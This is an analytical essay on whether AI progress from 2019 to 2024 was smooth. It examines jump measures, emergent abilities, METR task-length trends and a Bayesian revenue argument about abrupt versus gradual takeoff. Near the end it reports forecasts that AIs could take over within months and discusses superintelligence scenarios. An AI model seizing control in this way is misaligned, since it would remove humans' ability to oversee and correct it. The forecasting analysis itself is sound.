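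## Whether progress from 2019 to 2024 was smooth

A jump is a departure from a trend, so anyone who claims that AI made no jumps between 2019 and 2024 has to choose what to measure and how to extrapolate from its past values. In the argument over EfficientZero, for example, the size of the gain depended on whether people counted points scored or hours of practice.

### Counting a jump in years

AI Impacts' *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015), which the group substantially updated in 2020, measures a jump by how many years early it came. In its example, a record stood at 600 units five years ago and had been rising by two units a year. A new record of 800 adds 200 units, which would have taken 100 years at the old rate. It took five, so the record came 95 years early. AI Impacts calls a jump moderate if it came 10 to 100 years early and large if it came more than 100 years early.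 A jump is also "robust" if the earlier trend was clear enough that the new point falls outside any plausible continuation of it.

*Discontinuous progress in history* (Grace, 2020) covers 38 trends in about 21 areas of technology and reports at least one jump of ten years or more in 20 of the trends. It counts 88 such jumps but classifies only 20 as robust. Only ten events produced a jump that was both large and robust: the Pyramid of Djoser, the steamship Great Eastern, the first two transatlantic telegraph cables, the first non-stop transatlantic flight, the George Washington Bridge, the Paris Gun, nuclear weapons, the intercontinental missile and a high-temperature superconductor.

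These numbers are a loose upper bound on how often technology jumps, because the researchers picked trends that looked likely to contain jumps. They are also hard to apply to AI. Trends averaged one large, robust jump per thousand years, so 20 AI benchmarks followed for five years should produce about 0.1 jumps. But 1.4 per cent of new data points were such jumps, so if each benchmark saw ten new records in that time, the same 20 should produce about three. The second estimate is almost thirty times the first because AI researchers set records much more often than bridge builders do.

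Several historical cases look abrupt on only one measure. The 1858 telegraph cable took 16 hours to carry a 98-word message. That was far faster than a ship, but a ship was still faster for anything over about 1,400 words. Nuclear weapons were about 7,000 years ahead of the previous trend in energy per unit of weight, but they were not clearly cheaper than ordinary explosives for the same effect.

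The shape of the projected trend matters as much. The Great Eastern was about 400 years ahead of an exponential projection of ship size. But warships of the period had followed a steeper, hyperbolic curve, and the Great Eastern was only 11 or 13 years ahead of that.

A jump can also come from steady progress that crosses a threshold. In 1903 the Wright brothers' aeroplane was already about as fast as an ocean liner, but it could fly only a few hundred feet. Aeroplanes gained speed and range for 16 years without affecting the speed record for crossing the Atlantic. When their range reached the width of the ocean, the record rose about fourfold at once. The intercontinental missile produced a similar jump, and Grace points out that an observer could have predicted it by noticing that rockets were gaining speed faster than aeroplanes.

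Christiano expects few jumps in things that people work hard to improve, and the historical cases give this view weak support. The 16 trends that tracked a single feature of a product, such as the size of a ship, averaged 4.6 jumps each, while the other 22 averaged 0.7. Grace left open whether effort explains the difference. She also found that jumps tend to come with a lasting change in the rate of progress. Fifteen of the trends sped up or slowed down sharply, and in 14 of those at least one such change coincided with a jump.

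Only two of the trends came from AI, and neither had a jump that put it ten years ahead of trend. The best chess programs improved so evenly from 1984 to 2018 that a point four years ahead of trend in 2008 stands out. AlexNet, the 2012 image-recognition program that started the boom in neural networks, was only a few years ahead of a two-year-old trend.

Ten years is a very demanding threshold in a field as fast-moving as AI. If a measure doubles every seven months, a ten-year jump multiplies it by more than 100,000. The successor to a model that can do half-minute tasks would have to do tasks lasting more than 1,000 hours. Hardly anyone on either side expected such a jump before 2024, so we learn little from its absence. A useful test for this period has to count jumps worth one or two years.

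### The same models, smooth and abrupt

Researchers train a language model to predict text, and its loss measures how badly it predicts. For several years before and after GPT-3, loss fell along a regular curve as developers used more computing power. Brown and colleagues (2020), in *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners*, the paper that introduced GPT-3, trained eight models of different sizes and fitted this curve to them:

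loss = 2.57 × *C*^(−0.048)

Here *C* is the amount of computation used in training, where one unit is a thousand trillion operations a second for one day. The second-largest model, with 13 billion parameters, used about 270 units, and the largest, with 175 billion, used about 3,640. The curve predicts losses of 1.97 and 1.73 for these models, a fall of 12 per cent.

Brown and colleagues also tested the models on arithmetic, where two similar improvements in loss had very different effects. Going from 1.3 to 13 billion parameters lowered the loss by about 10 per cent but left accuracy on three-digit addition below 10 per cent. Going from 13 to 175 billion lowered the loss by slightly more and raised accuracy to 80 per cent.

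An invented example shows how this can happen. Suppose one new model comes out each year. An answer has ten parts, a model is equally likely to get each part right, and the answer counts only if all ten are right.

| Year | Chance of getting each part right | Average number of wrong parts | Fully correct answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 5 | 0.1% |
| 2 | 60% | 4 | 0.6% |
| 3 | 70% | 3 | 2.8% |
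| 4 | 80% | 2 | 10.7% |
| 5 | 90% | 1 | 34.9% |

The number of wrong parts falls by exactly one each year, so there is no jump on that measure. The share of fully correct answers rises by 24 points in the fifth year, after averaging 3.5 points a year. By AI Impacts' method, that is nearly seven years of progress in one. On an exponential projection of the same scores, however, the fifth year falls below the trend, because the score only tripled after multiplying almost fivefold each year.

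The loss curve also plots loss against computing power, not time. If a developer suddenly spends a hundred times more, ability can jump from one year to the next even though the curve is smooth. Smooth scaling rules out one source of jumps, an unexpected return on spending, but it doesn't rule out sudden increases in spending.

### The dispute over emergent abilities

In *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (2022), Wei and colleagues collected dozens of cases like three-digit addition. They called an ability emergent if smaller models lack it and larger ones have it, so that nobody could have predicted it by extrapolating from the smaller ones. For example, on a broad exam covering 57 subjects, models of about 10 billion parameters or fewer did no better than guessing, while models of 70 to 280 billion did much better. If AI abilities appear this way, believers in abrupt takeoff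 can cite them as a precedent for how a dangerous ability might appear.

Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023), in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, argued that the scoring produced many of these leaps. They made the same calculation as in the table and tested it on GPT-3's arithmetic. When they gave credit for partly correct answers, the sudden rise became a gradual one. With more test questions, they could also see that the smaller models did slightly better than chance. On BIG-Bench, a collection of more than 200 language tasks, over 92 per cent of the claimed emergent abilities appeared under just two scoring rules. One requires the whole answer to match, and the other gives credit only if the model ranks the right option first. They also produced "emergent" abilities in image models by choosing a harsh enough scoring rule.

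Wei and colleagues had already considered this explanation. They accepted that all-or-nothing scoring can hide gradual gains, but they did not think it explained every sudden gain, since some appeared on tasks where the model only picks a category. All-or-nothing scoring also sometimes measures what people care about. An accountant can't use a sum with one wrong digit, and a break-in that needs ten steps fails if only nine work. Schaeffer and colleagues explain why an ability can appear suddenly without any sudden change inside the model, but its appearance is still sudden for anyone who relies on it.

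Later work supports part of the original claim. *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (Du et al., 2024) compared models by loss instead of size. On some tasks, performance stayed at chance until the loss fell below a certain value, and then climbed. This happened even with a score that gives partial credit, so the scoring rule cannot explain every threshold.

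Such thresholds can sometimes be predicted. Snell and colleagues (2024), in *Predicting Emergent Capabilities by Finetuning*, gave small models extra training on a task, which made the ability appear earlier. From this they could forecast when models without the extra training would acquire it, even if those models needed up to four times as much computing power. This warning is useful but short, since GPT-3's largest model used almost 14 times as much computing power as the second largest. Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Distributional Scaling Laws for Emergent Capabilities*, trained small models many times from different random starting points. Some models learned a skill while others of the same size did not. The share that learned it rose gradually with size, although any one series of increasingly large models could show a leap.

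A model's abilities can appear abruptly even if its loss falls smoothly, but many published examples make the change look more abrupt than it was. Neither side of the takeoff dispute can use "emergence" as evidence without specifying the score used to measure it.

### Whether GPT-3 was a discontinuity

GPT-3 was a jump in size, but not in perplexity or economic value. GPT-2 had 1.5 billion parameters in February 2019. A year later the largest ordinary language model was Microsoft's Turing-NLG, with 17 billion, and GPT-3 followed in May 2020 with 175 billion. At the previous year's pace, that tenfold increase would have taken nearly a year. It took three and a half months, so GPT-3 arrived about eight months early.

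That is a modest jump in how much OpenAI was willing to spend. Predictions improved about as much as the loss curve implied. The best perplexity on Penn Treebank for a model not trained on that collection fell from 35.8 to 20.5, which looks dramatic for the time it took but ordinary for the increase in computing power. Forecasters on Metaculus had expected more progress on Penn Treebank in 2019 than researchers made, although a badly worded question explains most of the error.

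The best evidence that GPT-3 was a discontinuity is what it could do from a few examples in its instructions, without further training, such as three-digit addition. But nobody had recorded these abilities in earlier models, so there was no trend to compare GPT-3 against. AI Impacts would need at least a short series of earlier scores to express the jump in years of progress. People who felt that GPT-3 was a leap may well have been right, but without those scores, the leap can't be measured in years for the abilities that impressed them most.

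### Benchmarks, ratings and revenue

Scores on some individual benchmarks did jump. Every two years, research groups compete to predict the shapes of proteins that laboratories have just worked out. On the hardest proteins, the best group's typical score was about 40 out of 100 in 2016, just under 60 in 2018 and 87 in 2020, when AlphaFold 2 won. If scores had kept rising at the 2016 to 2018 rate, they would have reached AlphaFold 2's level only about a year later. But the 2018 winner was an earlier DeepMind system, and scores had hardly moved in the decade before that. At that older rate, the gains made by the two systems together would have taken decades longer.

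In 2021 the best score on the MATH benchmark, a set of problems from school mathematics competitions, was 6.9 per cent. The researcher Jacob Steinhardt commissioned professional forecasters to predict the best score for June 2022, and their median answer was 12.7 per cent. Steinhardt (2022) reported in *AI Forecasting: One Year In* that the actual score was 50.3 per cent, achieved by a Google model called Minerva. The gain was more than seven times what the forecasters had predicted. Google had combined several known methods, including training on scientific papers, having the model write out its reasoning, and taking the most common of many answers.

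Human ratings are harder to track because no single series covers the period. Chatbot Arena, where visitors vote between the answers of two unnamed models, opened only in 2023. An earlier comparison suggests a step. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang et al., 2022) describes versions of GPT-3 trained on people's judgements of its answers. Raters preferred a version with 1.3 billion parameters to the original with 175 billion. The extra training improved usefulness more than making the model over 100 times larger did, and it used a small fraction of the compute. A chart of loss would not have shown this improvement.

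Revenue rose even more sharply. Press reports put OpenAI's revenue at about $28 million in 2022 and at an annual rate of about $1.6 billion by the end of 2023, after it released ChatGPT. But a product that starts with almost no revenue can easily grow fiftyfold, and the total was still too small to notice in world output.

### METR's task lengths

METR, a non-profit organisation that tests AI systems, pays skilled programmers and other specialists to do many tasks and uses the time they take as a single scale of difficulty. As *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains, METR then fits a curve for each model that predicts its chance of success from the human time, and finds the task length at which that chance is 50 per cent. A model with a two-hour "time horizon" succeeds about half the time at tasks that take a person two hours, though the model itself usually needs much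 less time.

From 2019 to early 2025, this length doubled about every seven months, and an exponential curve fitted the data much better than a straight line or a hyperbola. The trend is the best evidence that progress was smooth, because it covers the whole period and tracks something close to useful work.

The averaging accounts for part of that smoothness. On tasks of 90 minutes to three hours, GPT-5 always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest. Success on each task is therefore closer to all-or-nothing than gradual. When models start succeeding at hundreds of such tasks at different times, the total rises steadily. METR's trend is therefore compatible with almost any particular ability arriving suddenly.

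The largest step in the period came with GPT-4. METR originally estimated about 36 seconds for GPT-3.5 and five and a half minutes for GPT-4, released about a year later. The trend implied a three- to fourfold gain over that time, so this ninefold gain put GPT-4 about eight months ahead of it. But METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026), a revision with 228 tasks instead of 170, lowered the estimate for GPT-4 to 3.5 minutes, with a margin of error from 1.6 to 6.9. A model exactly on trend would have scored about 2.2 minutes, which is within that margin. METR's measurements of this period are too imprecise to distinguish a jump of several months from no jump.

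The revision left the doubling time for the whole period at 196 days, although it did not retest any model from before 2023. It shortened the doubling time from 165 days to 131 for models since 2023, and from 109 days to 89 for models since 2024. METR attributes the change partly to a different mix of tasks. *METR Time Horizons* notes that METR had suspected from the start that the pace was faster in 2024, but had only six data points to go on. The research group Epoch AI also found a clear acceleration on several measures, apparently beginning with the reasoning models of 2024, which work through a problem at length before answering. Its measures mostly cover programming and mathematics, where developers can check answers automatically and train on the results.

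AI Impacts' method counts jumps in progress, not increases in its pace. In *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, Ryan Greenblatt (2025) thought progress in 2025 was somewhat faster than before but saw no very large jumps, even though several developers had trained models much bigger than GPT-4. The pace rose again in 2026, when METR estimated that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast as before, as reported in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026).

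The scale may create some of the bend. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed METR's data and found that tasks of 2 to 30 minutes are almost equally hard for AI. Raising a model's time horizon from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to five hours, though both are tenfold gains. The best models passed through the 2-to-30-minute range in 2023 and 2024, so a small improvement would have greatly increased their measured time horizons.

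The doubling time is more robust than the individual time horizon estimates. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) allowed for uncertainty about how long people need for each task. The doubling time changed by less than 10 per cent in every version of the analysis, but a consistent error in the human times could change the horizons by a factor of 2.3. METR (2026) reported that correcting one modelling mistake lowered the estimates for recent models by up to 20 per cent, with less effect on earlier ones.

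METR's latest revision, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), came out on 20 November 2026 and adds much longer tasks and more open-ended ones, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Growth is still exponential on some abilities, but models are weaker where success takes judgement. When METR asked models to design new tests for AI, its staff found none of the designs useful. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, objects that estimates based on METR's scale are too high. At 80 per cent reliability, they were 33 times the length of task that AI could handle in OpenAI's own work. The trend would be just as smooth if this gap were constant, but Naam finds that it is growing. No comparable record of judgement or everyday work goes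 back to 2019.

### From a cow to the Riemann hypothesis

The blogger Scott Alexander described a hypothetical hard takeoff in *Should AI Be Open?* (2015). On 1 January, a toy AI is as smart as a cow. By 1 February, it has proved the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers, and started building a ring around the sun.

AI has since proved the Riemann hypothesis. On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof found with the company's AI, Claude, as the newsletter Understanding AI reported in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (2026). The proof came as 17 million lines of Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step. The Lean and Mathlib communities certified it as correct the next day, in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). Nobody can say exactly when AI was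 as smart as a cow, but the years before the proof are well documented:

- In 2020, GPT-3 could usually add three-digit numbers.
- In 2022, Minerva solved half of a set of school competition problems.
- In July 2024, DeepMind's systems reached the standard of a silver medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad, the leading contest for school students.
- In July 2025, models from OpenAI and DeepMind reached the gold standard.
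- In November 2026, Claude and Alpöge proved the Riemann hypothesis.

In mathematics, at least, progress was far more gradual than the one-month leap in Alexander's picture. Going from GPT-3 to the proof took six and a half years, almost 80 times as long, and GPT-3 could already do things no cow can. During those years, mathematicians watched AI pass every stage from sums to olympiads.

The comparison has limits. Alexander was describing what would count as a hard takeoff, a worry he attributed to Bostrom and others, and was not predicting a date. His AI is also equally good at everything, so if it can prove the theorem, it can also rebuild the solar system. Claude had a mathematician guiding its approach, and the models of 2026 still design poor tests. A believer in abrupt takeoff can reasonably answer that the AI Alexander described does not exist yet and that mathematics turned out not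 to require it. But they would then be conceding that people in 2015 were wrong to treat such a proof as a sign that takeoff was over.

Whether progress looks smooth here also depends on the measure. The last stretch, from a gold medal in a school contest to a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, the most famous problem in mathematics, took 16 months. If the measure is only whether AI had proved the hypothesis, progress was a single jump from zero to one in 2026.

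### Which claims survive a change of measure

On nearly every broad measure, no model between 2019 and 2024 was more than about a year ahead of trend. The largest departures were GPT-3's size and GPT-4's task length, each about eight months ahead, though the GPT-4 figure may be a measurement error. No system went from weak to superhuman across many fields at once on any measure. Language models' loss fell smoothly with computing power throughout the period.

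Some individual benchmarks did show jumps. Those in protein structure and competition mathematics surprised specialists, and about a hundred groups were competing in protein structure at the time. Whether progress kept a constant pace depends on whether one fits a single trend line from 2019 or a separate one from 2023. Whether new abilities arrived gradually depends on the ability and on whether partial success counts.

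The premise that the jumps did not come is therefore true only in the sense that no model was years ahead on a measure that averages over many tasks. Believers in abrupt takeoff who expected leaps in general ability have to count that against their view. But there were several sudden gains on particular tasks, which is what Yudkowsky seemed to expect after AlphaGo.

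## How much smooth progress should lower credence in abrupt takeoff

AI made no broad leap between 2019 and 2024, so people who thought such a leap was more likely if takeoff would be abrupt should lower their credence in abrupt takeoff. Christiano made the most explicit attempt to estimate by how much in an online discussion in 2023, using revenue instead of test scores. He reasoned that both camps expect AI to cause explosive growth eventually, so they can compare their views by predicting how much AI will earn before then.

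### Christiano's revenue calculation

On the gradual view, Christiano expected general AI systems to earn tens of trillions of dollars a year before explosive growth begins. On the abrupt view they earn less, but he did not know how much less, so he used a range from $10 million to $10 trillion a year. The bottom represents "ten people in a basement" who build the decisive system, and the top is just below the earnings expected on the gradual view. He spread the probability evenly on a logarithmic scale, so each tenfold step has a probability of one sixth.

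If revenue reaches *r* dollars a year and takeoff has not begun, every part of the range below *r* drops out. The probability of getting that far on the abrupt view is

P(no takeoff by *r* | abrupt) = (13 − log₁₀ *r*) / 6

because $10 trillion is 10¹³ dollars. On the gradual view the probability is 1 for any *r* up to $10 trillion. The likelihood ratio in favour of gradual takeoff is therefore 6 / (13 − log₁₀ *r*).

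Christiano guessed that revenue in 2023 would be about $1 billion. That uses up two of the six steps and gives a ratio of 6/4, or 3:2. He thought revenue was on track to reach $10 billion within two or three years. At $100 billion, four steps are used up and the ratio is 3:1. Each tenfold rise increases the ratio by a larger factor than the one before, because fewer steps remain. Going from $1 billion to $10 billion multiplies the ratio by 1.33, and going from $100 billion to $1 trillion doubles it.

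Measuring in dollars instead of years keeps the test from being mainly about timing, because a takeoff that starts when AI earns very little is abrupt whatever the year. One commenter missed this and summarised Christiano's argument as saying that Yudkowsky had thought AGI might have arrived by now, and it hadn't. Christiano accepted the summary only if "now" meant when AI earns about $1 billion a year. He was not sure that he and Yudkowsky disagreed much about dates.

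The same commenter pointed out that the evidence should also favour the view that AGI is impossible. Christiano's calculation leaves this view out, but it is easy to add. Elsewhere in the discussion, Christiano put the chance of such rapid growth in revenue and investment at about 25 per cent if deep learning is not going to transform the world. Suppose someone starts with a third each on gradual takeoff, abrupt takeoff and no takeoff, and thinks the probability of AI earning $100 billion before any takeoff is 1, 1/3 and 1/4 respectively. Once AI has earned that much, they should put 63 per cent on gradual takeoff, 21 on abrupt takeoff and 16 on none. Abrupt takeoff then makes up a quarter of the total probability of a takeoff, the same share as when only the two takeoff views are compared.

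### The calculation with 2026 revenue

Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, estimates that OpenAI and Anthropic's combined annualised revenue had reached $100 billion by July 2026. Superforecasters had expected $90 billion by the end of the year. You and Bye (2026), in *An update on AI’s most important number*, trace the rise from $2.1 billion at the start of 2024 to $6.5 billion at the start of 2025, $30 billion at the start of 2026 and $105 billion by August. Christiano's guess about when revenue would reach $10 billion was therefore about right.

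The table applies his formula to four people who had different credences in abrupt takeoff before revenue passed $10 million. The first column of credences starts with Christiano's own, which was one third.

| Revenue reached without a takeoff | Ratio for gradual takeoff | From 33% | From 50% | From 90% | From 99% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| $1 billion | 1.5 | 25% | 40% | 86% | 98.5% |
| $10 billion | 2 | 20% | 33% | 82% | 98.0% |
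| $100 billion | 3 | 14% | 25% | 75% | 97.1% |
| $1 trillion | 6 | 8% | 14% | 60% | 94.3% |

At $100 billion, someone who started with 50 per cent credence in abrupt takeoff has dropped to 25 per cent, while someone who started at 99 per cent has dropped only to 97. But the second person's credence in a gradual takeoff has tripled, from 1 to 3 per cent, which could matter if they are deciding how much effort to put into planning for one.

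The revenue figures are less reliable than they look. An annualised rate extends recent sales to a whole year, so it exceeds what a fast-growing company has earned. Rijo (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO filing shows $16.3bn of revenue*, reports that Anthropic's revenue for the first half of 2026 was $16.3 billion, only half of what its July rate of $65 billion would imply for six months. You and Bye also note that Anthropic counts the full price of sales through cloud platforms, while OpenAI counts only its share. Axios (2026) gave a higher combined rate for the two companies in July, about $120 billion. Other companies sell AI too, and You and Bye cite an estimate of nearly $200 billion for the whole generative AI market.

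Later figures are higher again. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Reports $81 Billion Run-Rate Revenue as of Oct. 31, 2026* (2026) and *OpenAI’s Annualized Revenue Holds at About $50 Billion Through November* (2026) imply combined annualized revenue of about $131 billion, although OpenAI's rate had not grown for two months.

These differences hardly matter on a logarithmic scale. The ratio is 2.6 at $50 billion, 3.2 at $131 billion and 3.5 at $200 billion, so someone who started at 50 per cent ends up between 22 and 28 per cent.

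### Changing the range and the shape

The assumed range matters much more than the revenue figures. Christiano chose the range, and a believer in abrupt takeoff may reject it. Whatever distribution they prefer, the update ratio is 1 / (1 − *f*), where *f* is the fraction of the abrupt view's probability that lay below the revenue AI has now reached. In Christiano's version, *f* is two thirds.

| Revenue at the start of an abrupt takeoff | Ratio at $100 billion | From 50% | From 90% | From 99% |
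|---|---|---|---|---|
| Even on a log scale, $10 million to $10 trillion | 3 | 25% | 75% | 97% |
| Same, with an upper limit of $100 trillion | 2.3 | 30% | 79% | 98% |
| Same, with an upper limit of $1 trillion | 5 | 17% | 64% | 95% |
| Same, with a lower limit of $1 billion | 2 | 33% | 82% | 98% |
| Log scale, weight rising steadily from zero at the bottom | 1.8 | 36% | 83% | 98% |
| Log scale, weight falling steadily to zero at the top | 9 | 10% | 50% | 92% |
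| All of it above $1 trillion | 1 | 50% | 90% | 99% |
| Even in plain dollars, up to $10 trillion | 1.01 | 50% | 90% | 99% |

Christiano himself offered the $100 trillion limit as a more generous version. The $1 trillion limit suits someone who shares Yudkowsky's expectation that world output will follow its trend until AI overwhelms it, since several trillion dollars of AI revenue would probably show up in the statistics. Revenue of $100 billion doesn't contradict that expectation, because even the whole generative AI market is only around a thousandth of the world economy by You and Bye's estimate.

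The falling weight gives the largest update and most closely matches the 2008 picture, in which a small project with a simple method overtakes everyone. Someone who was 90 per cent sure of that version should now be 50 per cent sure. People who expected a well-funded laboratory to cross the threshold late, after years of useful products, should lower their credence much less.

An even spread in plain dollars puts 90 per cent of the probability above $1 trillion, although it seems a natural choice. Anyone who adopts it expects AI to become one of the world's largest industries before takeoff, which is close to the gradualist view.

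Some people might expect low AI revenue at takeoff only because they expect takeoff soon. Christiano considered this the most realistic way to expect an abrupt takeoff without predicting anything about existing systems, since weaker AI would have no time to spread. Suppose that in 2022, when AI revenue was still tiny, someone with this view thought takeoff had a 50 per cent chance of starting within ten years, with the same risk each year. They would have seen a 76 per cent chance of reaching 2026 without takeoff. If gradualists were sure that no takeoff would come in those four years, the likelihood ratio is 1.3 in their favour, and a 50 per cent credence in this abrupt view falls to 43 per cent. The change is small because revenue grew so fast that there was little time for this view to be proved wrong. If the same growth had taken 20 years, the ratio would be 4.

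### What would have raised the credence

Christiano expected people to object that no comparable evidence could ever support abrupt takeoff. He replied, "I think that's just how it is". In his analogy, Alice thinks the world will end at time 1, and Bob thinks it will end at a random time between 0 and 1. Bob's view inevitably becomes less likely the longer the world survives.

This appears to break conservation of expected evidence, which requires any possible fall in credence to have a possible rise to balance it. But there is a counterweight. If the world ended at time 0.3, Bob would have been right and Alice wrong. For AI, the counterweight is a takeoff that starts while revenue is still low. Someone who begins at 50 per cent and uses Christiano's range faces two possible outcomes:

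| Outcome | Probability beforehand | Credence in abrupt takeoff afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Revenue reaches $100 billion without a takeoff | ½ × 1 + ½ × ⅓ = ⅔ | 25% |
| Takeoff starts before revenue reaches $100 billion | ½ × ⅔ = ⅓ | 100% |

The average is ⅔ × 25 + ⅓ × 100, or 50 per cent. The evidence looks biased against Bob because his view loses a little credence at every moment and could gain credence only once, at the end. Even if nobody survived to record that gain, people can include it when they work out their expectations in advance.

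The same arithmetic is awkward for people who were confident of abrupt takeoff. Someone who was 90 per cent sure of it, and accepted Christiano's range, should have given AI only a 40 per cent chance of earning $100 billion without a takeoff. For someone who was 99 per cent sure, the chance was 34 per cent. Both should have thought takeoff would probably come before AI earned that much. If they never expected that, the range does not describe their view, and they should say at what revenue they did expect takeoff.

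Christiano also conceded too much when he accepted that no comparable evidence could favour abrupt takeoff. Evidence that takeoff is close while revenue is still modest favours abrupt takeoff, and it can arrive before takeoff does. Some of his own recent statements suggest that takeoff is close. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Quickly, There's No Time*, reports that Christiano now predicts very rapid progress very soon and thinks AIs could take over within 6 to 12 months. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, expect AI that can replace all of a company's human researchers to arrive in 2027.

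Suppose takeoff starts within a year. At threefold annual growth, the two companies' $131 billion would become about $390 billion. At the 7.5-fold pace that You and Bye calculate for 2026, it would be just under $1 trillion. Both figures are well inside Christiano's 2023 range for the abrupt view, so his formula would put credence in abrupt takeoff at 100 per cent. That is too strong, because a sensible gradualist would leave some chance of takeoff at lower revenue. If someone had given a start between $100 billion and $1 trillion a 5 per cent chance under the gradual view and a one-in-six chance under the abrupt view, seeing takeoff start there would raise their credence in abrupt takeoff from today's 25 per cent to 77, more than reversing a four-year fall within one year.

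### Whether abrupt takeoff implies anything about revenue

In the same 2023 discussion, Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, rejected the first step of the calculation. He expected a fast takeoff, which he defined as less than two years between people widely knowing how AGI could work and the explosive change. But he did not think language models were an early form of AGI, so to him, Christiano was asking how much money a particular kind of ordinary software would make.

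Byrnes compared this to asking what the law of conservation of energy implies about the half-life of tritium, a radioactive form of hydrogen. The law implies nothing about it, so it would be silly to infer an even spread of probability from a femtosecond to the lifetime of the universe and then count the true half-life as evidence against the law. A physicist predicts the half-life from other knowledge. Similarly, Byrnes would forecast AI revenue from what the systems can do and how big the markets are. He objected that Christiano was treating the even spread as his prediction when he had not made it.

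This is a serious reply, and other participants supported it. One described the start of AGI as a phase change and argued that nobody can tell how fast progress will be afterward by watching progress beforehand. Someone who believes only this has no reason to expect either high or low revenue from today's systems.

Christiano answered that a theory of AGI may have no implications for revenue, but a claim about takeoff speed does. If weaker systems transform the world before AGI exists, takeoff is already gradual, and AGI matters much less to the outcome. A person who expects an abrupt takeoff must therefore expect weaker systems to have less effect than that. Unlike conservation of energy, which is compatible with every half-life, abrupt takeoff as Christiano measures it is incompatible with some levels of revenue. He accepted that the whole update might come as revenue rises from $1 trillion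 to $10 trillion, if the believer concentrated the improbability there. Whatever the shape of the distribution, *f* reaches 1 at the upper limit, so the view must lose credence by that point, although believers can choose when.

Part of the disagreement comes from definitions. Byrnes measures takeoff from the point when people know how to build AGI, so a takeoff could be fast by his definition even if language models had earned trillions over the preceding decades. We therefore can't use revenue to test whether takeoff will be fast in his sense. But his definition doesn't require large effects to be absent before takeoff, and that absence is what makes the abrupt view alarming to policymakers.

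Byrnes's second objection was that nobody could reasonably have predicted that AI short of AGI would never earn more than $1 billion. The language translation industry was worth about $60 billion a year, and tourists had used free online translators since the 1990s despite poor results. Christiano's view implied both that AI would pass $1 billion, which was obvious, and that it would pass $100 trillion, which was controversial. Byrnes thought that being right about the obvious prediction should add almost no credence to the controversial one.

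He is right about the ceiling on what weaker AI can earn, and someone persuaded by him could start the range at $1 billion, which gives a ratio of 2 at today's revenue. But revenue at takeoff could also be low because takeoff happens before companies use weaker AI. The ten people in a basement could believe that machines can translate and still finish before companies adopt machine translation. AI revenue reaching $100 billion does count against that possibility. Christiano also doubted that people could have been sure in advance that a network trained to imitate human text would handle customer support or write useful code.

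Some forecasters who expect a fast takeoff make predictions about revenue. *AI 2027*, a scenario that Todd describes as an especially aggressive takeoff, had the largest AI company earning $38 billion a year in September 2026, when Anthropic was earning around $65 billion. Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026), in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, treat revenue as one way to estimate how close AI is to automating programming, although they prefer to measure how much AI speeds up software engineers. Revenue of $100 billion is consistent with expectations like these, so for people who hold them the likelihood ratio so far is close to 1. They would have to lower their credence in abrupt takeoff more if revenue passed several trillion dollars with no takeoff.

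### Two bits against a confident prior

Another commenter, defending Yudkowsky, accepted that the evidence favoured Christiano but thought it too weak to complain about. The commenter described Yudkowsky's theory as dividing mental work into a weak kind and a strong kind that scales into general ability. The theory has implications for revenue only with extra assumptions about how much the weak kind can earn. High revenue should therefore make Yudkowsky less sure of those assumptions, but it is little evidence about whether the division exists.

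The commenter put the evidence against abrupt takeoff at about two bits. Each bit halves the odds, so two bits divide them by four. Someone who was 99.9 per cent sure of abrupt takeoff would then be 99.6 per cent sure. On the commenter's account, Yudkowsky could truthfully say that he had updated and that fast takeoff was still his dominant hypothesis. Critics could fairly call his starting credence too high, but they could not fairly accuse him of ignoring the evidence.

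The figure of two bits came from Christiano's estimate for a different claim, that scaling up deep learning would soon transform the world. His credence in that claim had risen from 25 to 50 per cent, which triples the odds. For takeoff, his calculation gave 0.6 bits in 2023 and gives 1.6 bits at $100 billion.

Christiano replied that a factor of two is about as much evidence as people normally get when comparing realistic views of a messy subject. He added that Yudkowsky was scornful of people who had given only a 50 per cent chance to the covid response being as inept as it was, although they too were off by only a factor of two. Ten factors of two take someone from 99.9 per cent down to about even odds, so Christiano thought people should not keep overlooking them one or two at a time. His larger complaint was that he could not tell where someone with Yudkowsky's view would ever concede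 a point.

Both are right. The commenter's arithmetic is correct, and a person can update properly without any visible change in what they say. But outsiders can't tell such a person from someone who hasn't updated at all. Stating the old and new credences, or at least their ratio, would show the difference. Someone who started at 99.9 per cent would say that their chance of being wrong has grown from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 250.

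Ryan Greenblatt published his own ratio in 2025, in reply to an essay defending the classic abrupt scenario. That scenario implied almost nothing about investment in earlier AI systems, while the gradual view implied that it would be massive, and it was. He put the update toward the gradual view at about 2:1 and said it would make little difference to anyone who was very confident. Christiano's formula gives a similar ratio for 2025, rising from 1.9 to 2.4 as the combined revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic rose from $6.5 billion to $30 billion. But investors spend heavily on AI partly because revenue is growing, so multiplying the two ratios would count much of the same evidence twice.

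Greenblatt gave about a 3 per cent chance to an extreme version of the scenario. In it, a small team with less computing power than 32 Nvidia H100 chips takes a system from unimpressive to superintelligent in under two weeks, before any better-equipped group has built powerful AI. A 2:1 update can't explain such a low figure, because undoing it would only raise the chance to about 6 per cent. Most of his doubt had other sources, including his view that computing power drives progress and that bad versions of a technology usually precede good ones. Even so, he didn't think the scenario was "already falsified".

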